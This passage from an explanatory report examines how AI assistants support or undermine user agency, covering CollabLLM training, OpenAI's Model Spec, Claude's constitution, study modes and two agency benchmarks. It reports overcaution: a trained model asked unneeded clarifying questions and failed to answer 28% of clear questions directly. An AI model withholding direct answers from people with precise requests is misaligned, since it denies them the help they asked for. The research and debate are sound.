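The training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it failed to answer 28% of clear questions directly, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Someone who writes precise requests would be worse off with the trained model.

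### Writing with an assistant that looks ahead

Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model with an instruction to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The finished document received at least 9 out of 10 from 57% of CollabLLM's users and 39% of the untrained model's users.

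Instructing the model to ask questions did not work as well as the training. People spent longer with the instructed version than with CollabLLM, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", though another had to repeat information they had already given. Everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, which probably favored one that asked useful questions. In an ordinary chat, a user of the untrained model might have stopped after two messages with an adequate draft.

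The experiment measured what people thought of the document and the conversation, but not whether they could write better afterwards, could defend what they had written, or felt it was theirs. The reward doesn't measure those things either. Each simulated user has a goal from the start, and the assistant scores well by quickly finding and meeting it. The woman in the shorter job-offer chat had no such goal, and the assistant's questions changed what she wanted to do. A reward that compares the outcome with what the user first wanted could count her change of mind as a failure.

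### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version's defaults included asking clarifying questions when necessary and being "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". A later version (OpenAI, 2025) recommended clarifying questions to prevent harmful misunderstandings, such as deleting all of a user's files after a request to "clean up my desktop". That reason for asking questions has little to do with helping the user think.

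The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dates from October 29, 2026. Human agency is now one of its five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI had already said of an earlier version that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

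OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the style of replies is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. This may not make replies shorter, because raters were also expressing a preference when they chose the longer answer. But a user's complaints about length, if the model stores them, are better evidence of what that user wants than a rater's choice between two replies to a stranger.

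The passages that Mowshowitz quotes address that problem more directly. OpenAI doesn't want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", or one that privately decides what a person really wants. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. The example is realistic, since some Claude users did regret messages that Claude had drafted.

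Assistants can still behave in ways that go against these aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which covers the company's general-access models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company prefers broad principles and keeps specific rules mainly for a few high-stakes prohibitions. The constitution therefore leaves the length of a reply to Claude's judgment. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should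 get a different kind of help. Under the constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking.

That standard fits the evidence on skill fairly well, but Claude often can't tell from a first message whether the person wants to learn, so it has to guess or ask.

### Modes for studying

Study modes let users say in advance that they want to learn, so the assistant doesn't have to guess. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025 that gives hints, asks guiding questions and checks what the student has understood before moving on. Anthropic introduced a learning mode with Claude for Education in April 2025 and later offered it to other users. Google added Guided Learning, which breaks problems into steps, to Gemini in August 2025.

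The tested tool most similar to a study mode is GPT Tutor, which gave students hints in Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey. But its instructions included the correct answers, which a general study mode doesn't have when a student types in their own homework.

A more important difference may be that the Turkish students couldn't switch their tutor to one that gave answers, whereas a student in study mode can turn it off or open a new chat. Students who tend to copy answers have little reason to turn it on. Those who choose a study mode may already be more motivated, so comparing their grades with other students' would be weak evidence of the mode's effect. A fair test would randomly assign access, examine all the students without AI, and include everyone given access in the results, whether or not they used it.

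### Deciding before seeing the answer

An interface can also slow users down without any change to the model, as Joshi and Vogel's awkward send buttons did. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early experiment with 199 people, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before they use an AI's advice. One made people decide for themselves first and then let them revise, another made them wait for the advice, and a third showed it only if they asked. The experiment used a simulated AI that gave a recommendation, not a chatbot.

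Taken together, the forcing designs reduced overreliance (agreeing with the AI when it was wrong) compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't, even though the latter might need the most help.

This is a serious problem for preference training. Many raters will prefer an assistant that answers at once to one that makes them commit to an answer first, even if they would make fewer mistakes with the second. The conflict isn't inevitable, though, since Asher and colleagues' fencing tutor was both popular and effective.

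Deciding before consulting an assistant may protect that particular decision without building a lasting skill. In Rani and colleagues' study, participants judged every news item before discussing it with GPT-4o, but got no better at judging new items alone. Because everyone judged first, the study can't show whether doing so helped. It suggests that a design can make people state a view without making them work out how to reach a better one.

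Such friction would make little sense in a chatbot when someone is looking up a fact. But someone choosing between two jobs has a view worth recording, and comparing it with the assistant's answer might show what the assistant missed.

### Scoring support for a user's agency

Two benchmarks are meant to measure whether assistants leave people in charge of their own thinking. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages as a user for each behavior. Another model, o3, then scored the replies out of 10, deducting points for specific faults. The researchers report the average scores as percentages.

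The average score for clarifying questions was only 24%, and 12 older models scored below 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Developers had evidently gotten models to ask more, though the benchmark can't show which training change was responsible. The behavior could be fragile. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but its score dropped when almost anything was added to the message, even a word limit.

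In the learning tests, users asked for guidance without a direct answer. The typical reply explained the whole procedure and then gave the answer anyway. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 62% and GPT-5 43%. In the decision tests, users asked the model to make a major choice for them and gave reasons why it should, such as being under stress. Models typically expressed hesitation, then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 60%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are better evidence of how much developers' choices matter than of which company is ahead now.

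A high score means a reply matched the researchers' idea of support. In the learning tests, a reply loses four points if it asks no guiding questions, so a single well-chosen hint can't score above 6. When 468 people rated some of the replies, their ratings agreed only weakly with each other (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while o3's scores agreed moderately with their average (0.58). So people don't share a clear idea of how a reply should support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training models to maximise the scores, and note that a user who knows their request is vague may still prefer an immediate answer.

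The second benchmark covers longer conversations about mental health. For Cognitive Atrophy Bench, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, collected 1,576 real counseling conversations and generated 42,230 replies with five models. Trained clinical reviewers rated a sample for behavior that might take coping and decisions away from the client. The overall risk score for a reply is

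$$\text{ARI}=\frac{D+E+R+F}{4}$$

*D* measures directive habits such as solving the problem for the client, *E* measures poorly judged empathy, *R* covers style and safety, and *F* counts warning signs. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher numbers mean more risk.

All five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations. Between the first and sixth turns, directive passages roughly doubled and open questions became less frequent. The models' approach changed when a client showed signs of vulnerability, but hardly changed when a client wanted somebody to fix the problem.

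The formula weights its four parts equally, so a low total can hide the behavior the benchmark is about. A reply that tells the client exactly what to do (*D* = 1) but is warm, clear and safe (*E* = 0.3, *R* = 0.5, *F* = 0) scores 0.45, which is better than any model's average. The directive score alone would be more informative for anyone worried about deference.

The clients in these transcripts were talking to human counselors. The models only wrote replies to the recorded messages, so no client reacted to a model's advice or came to depend on it. Some of the increase in directive replies may have occurred because counseling sessions often move from exploring a problem to planning what to do.

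Neither team has linked its benchmark's scores to changes in people. Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026), in *When AI helps too much*, say that they aren't diagnosing users or claiming that one conversation does harm, and Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomized trials of the behaviors they score. The experiments with tutors give some indirect support for withholding answers and asking guiding questions, but there is much less evidence for refusing to make a user's decision for them. A user who is told the choice is theirs may think it through, ask another chatbot, or accept whichever option the assistant described first.
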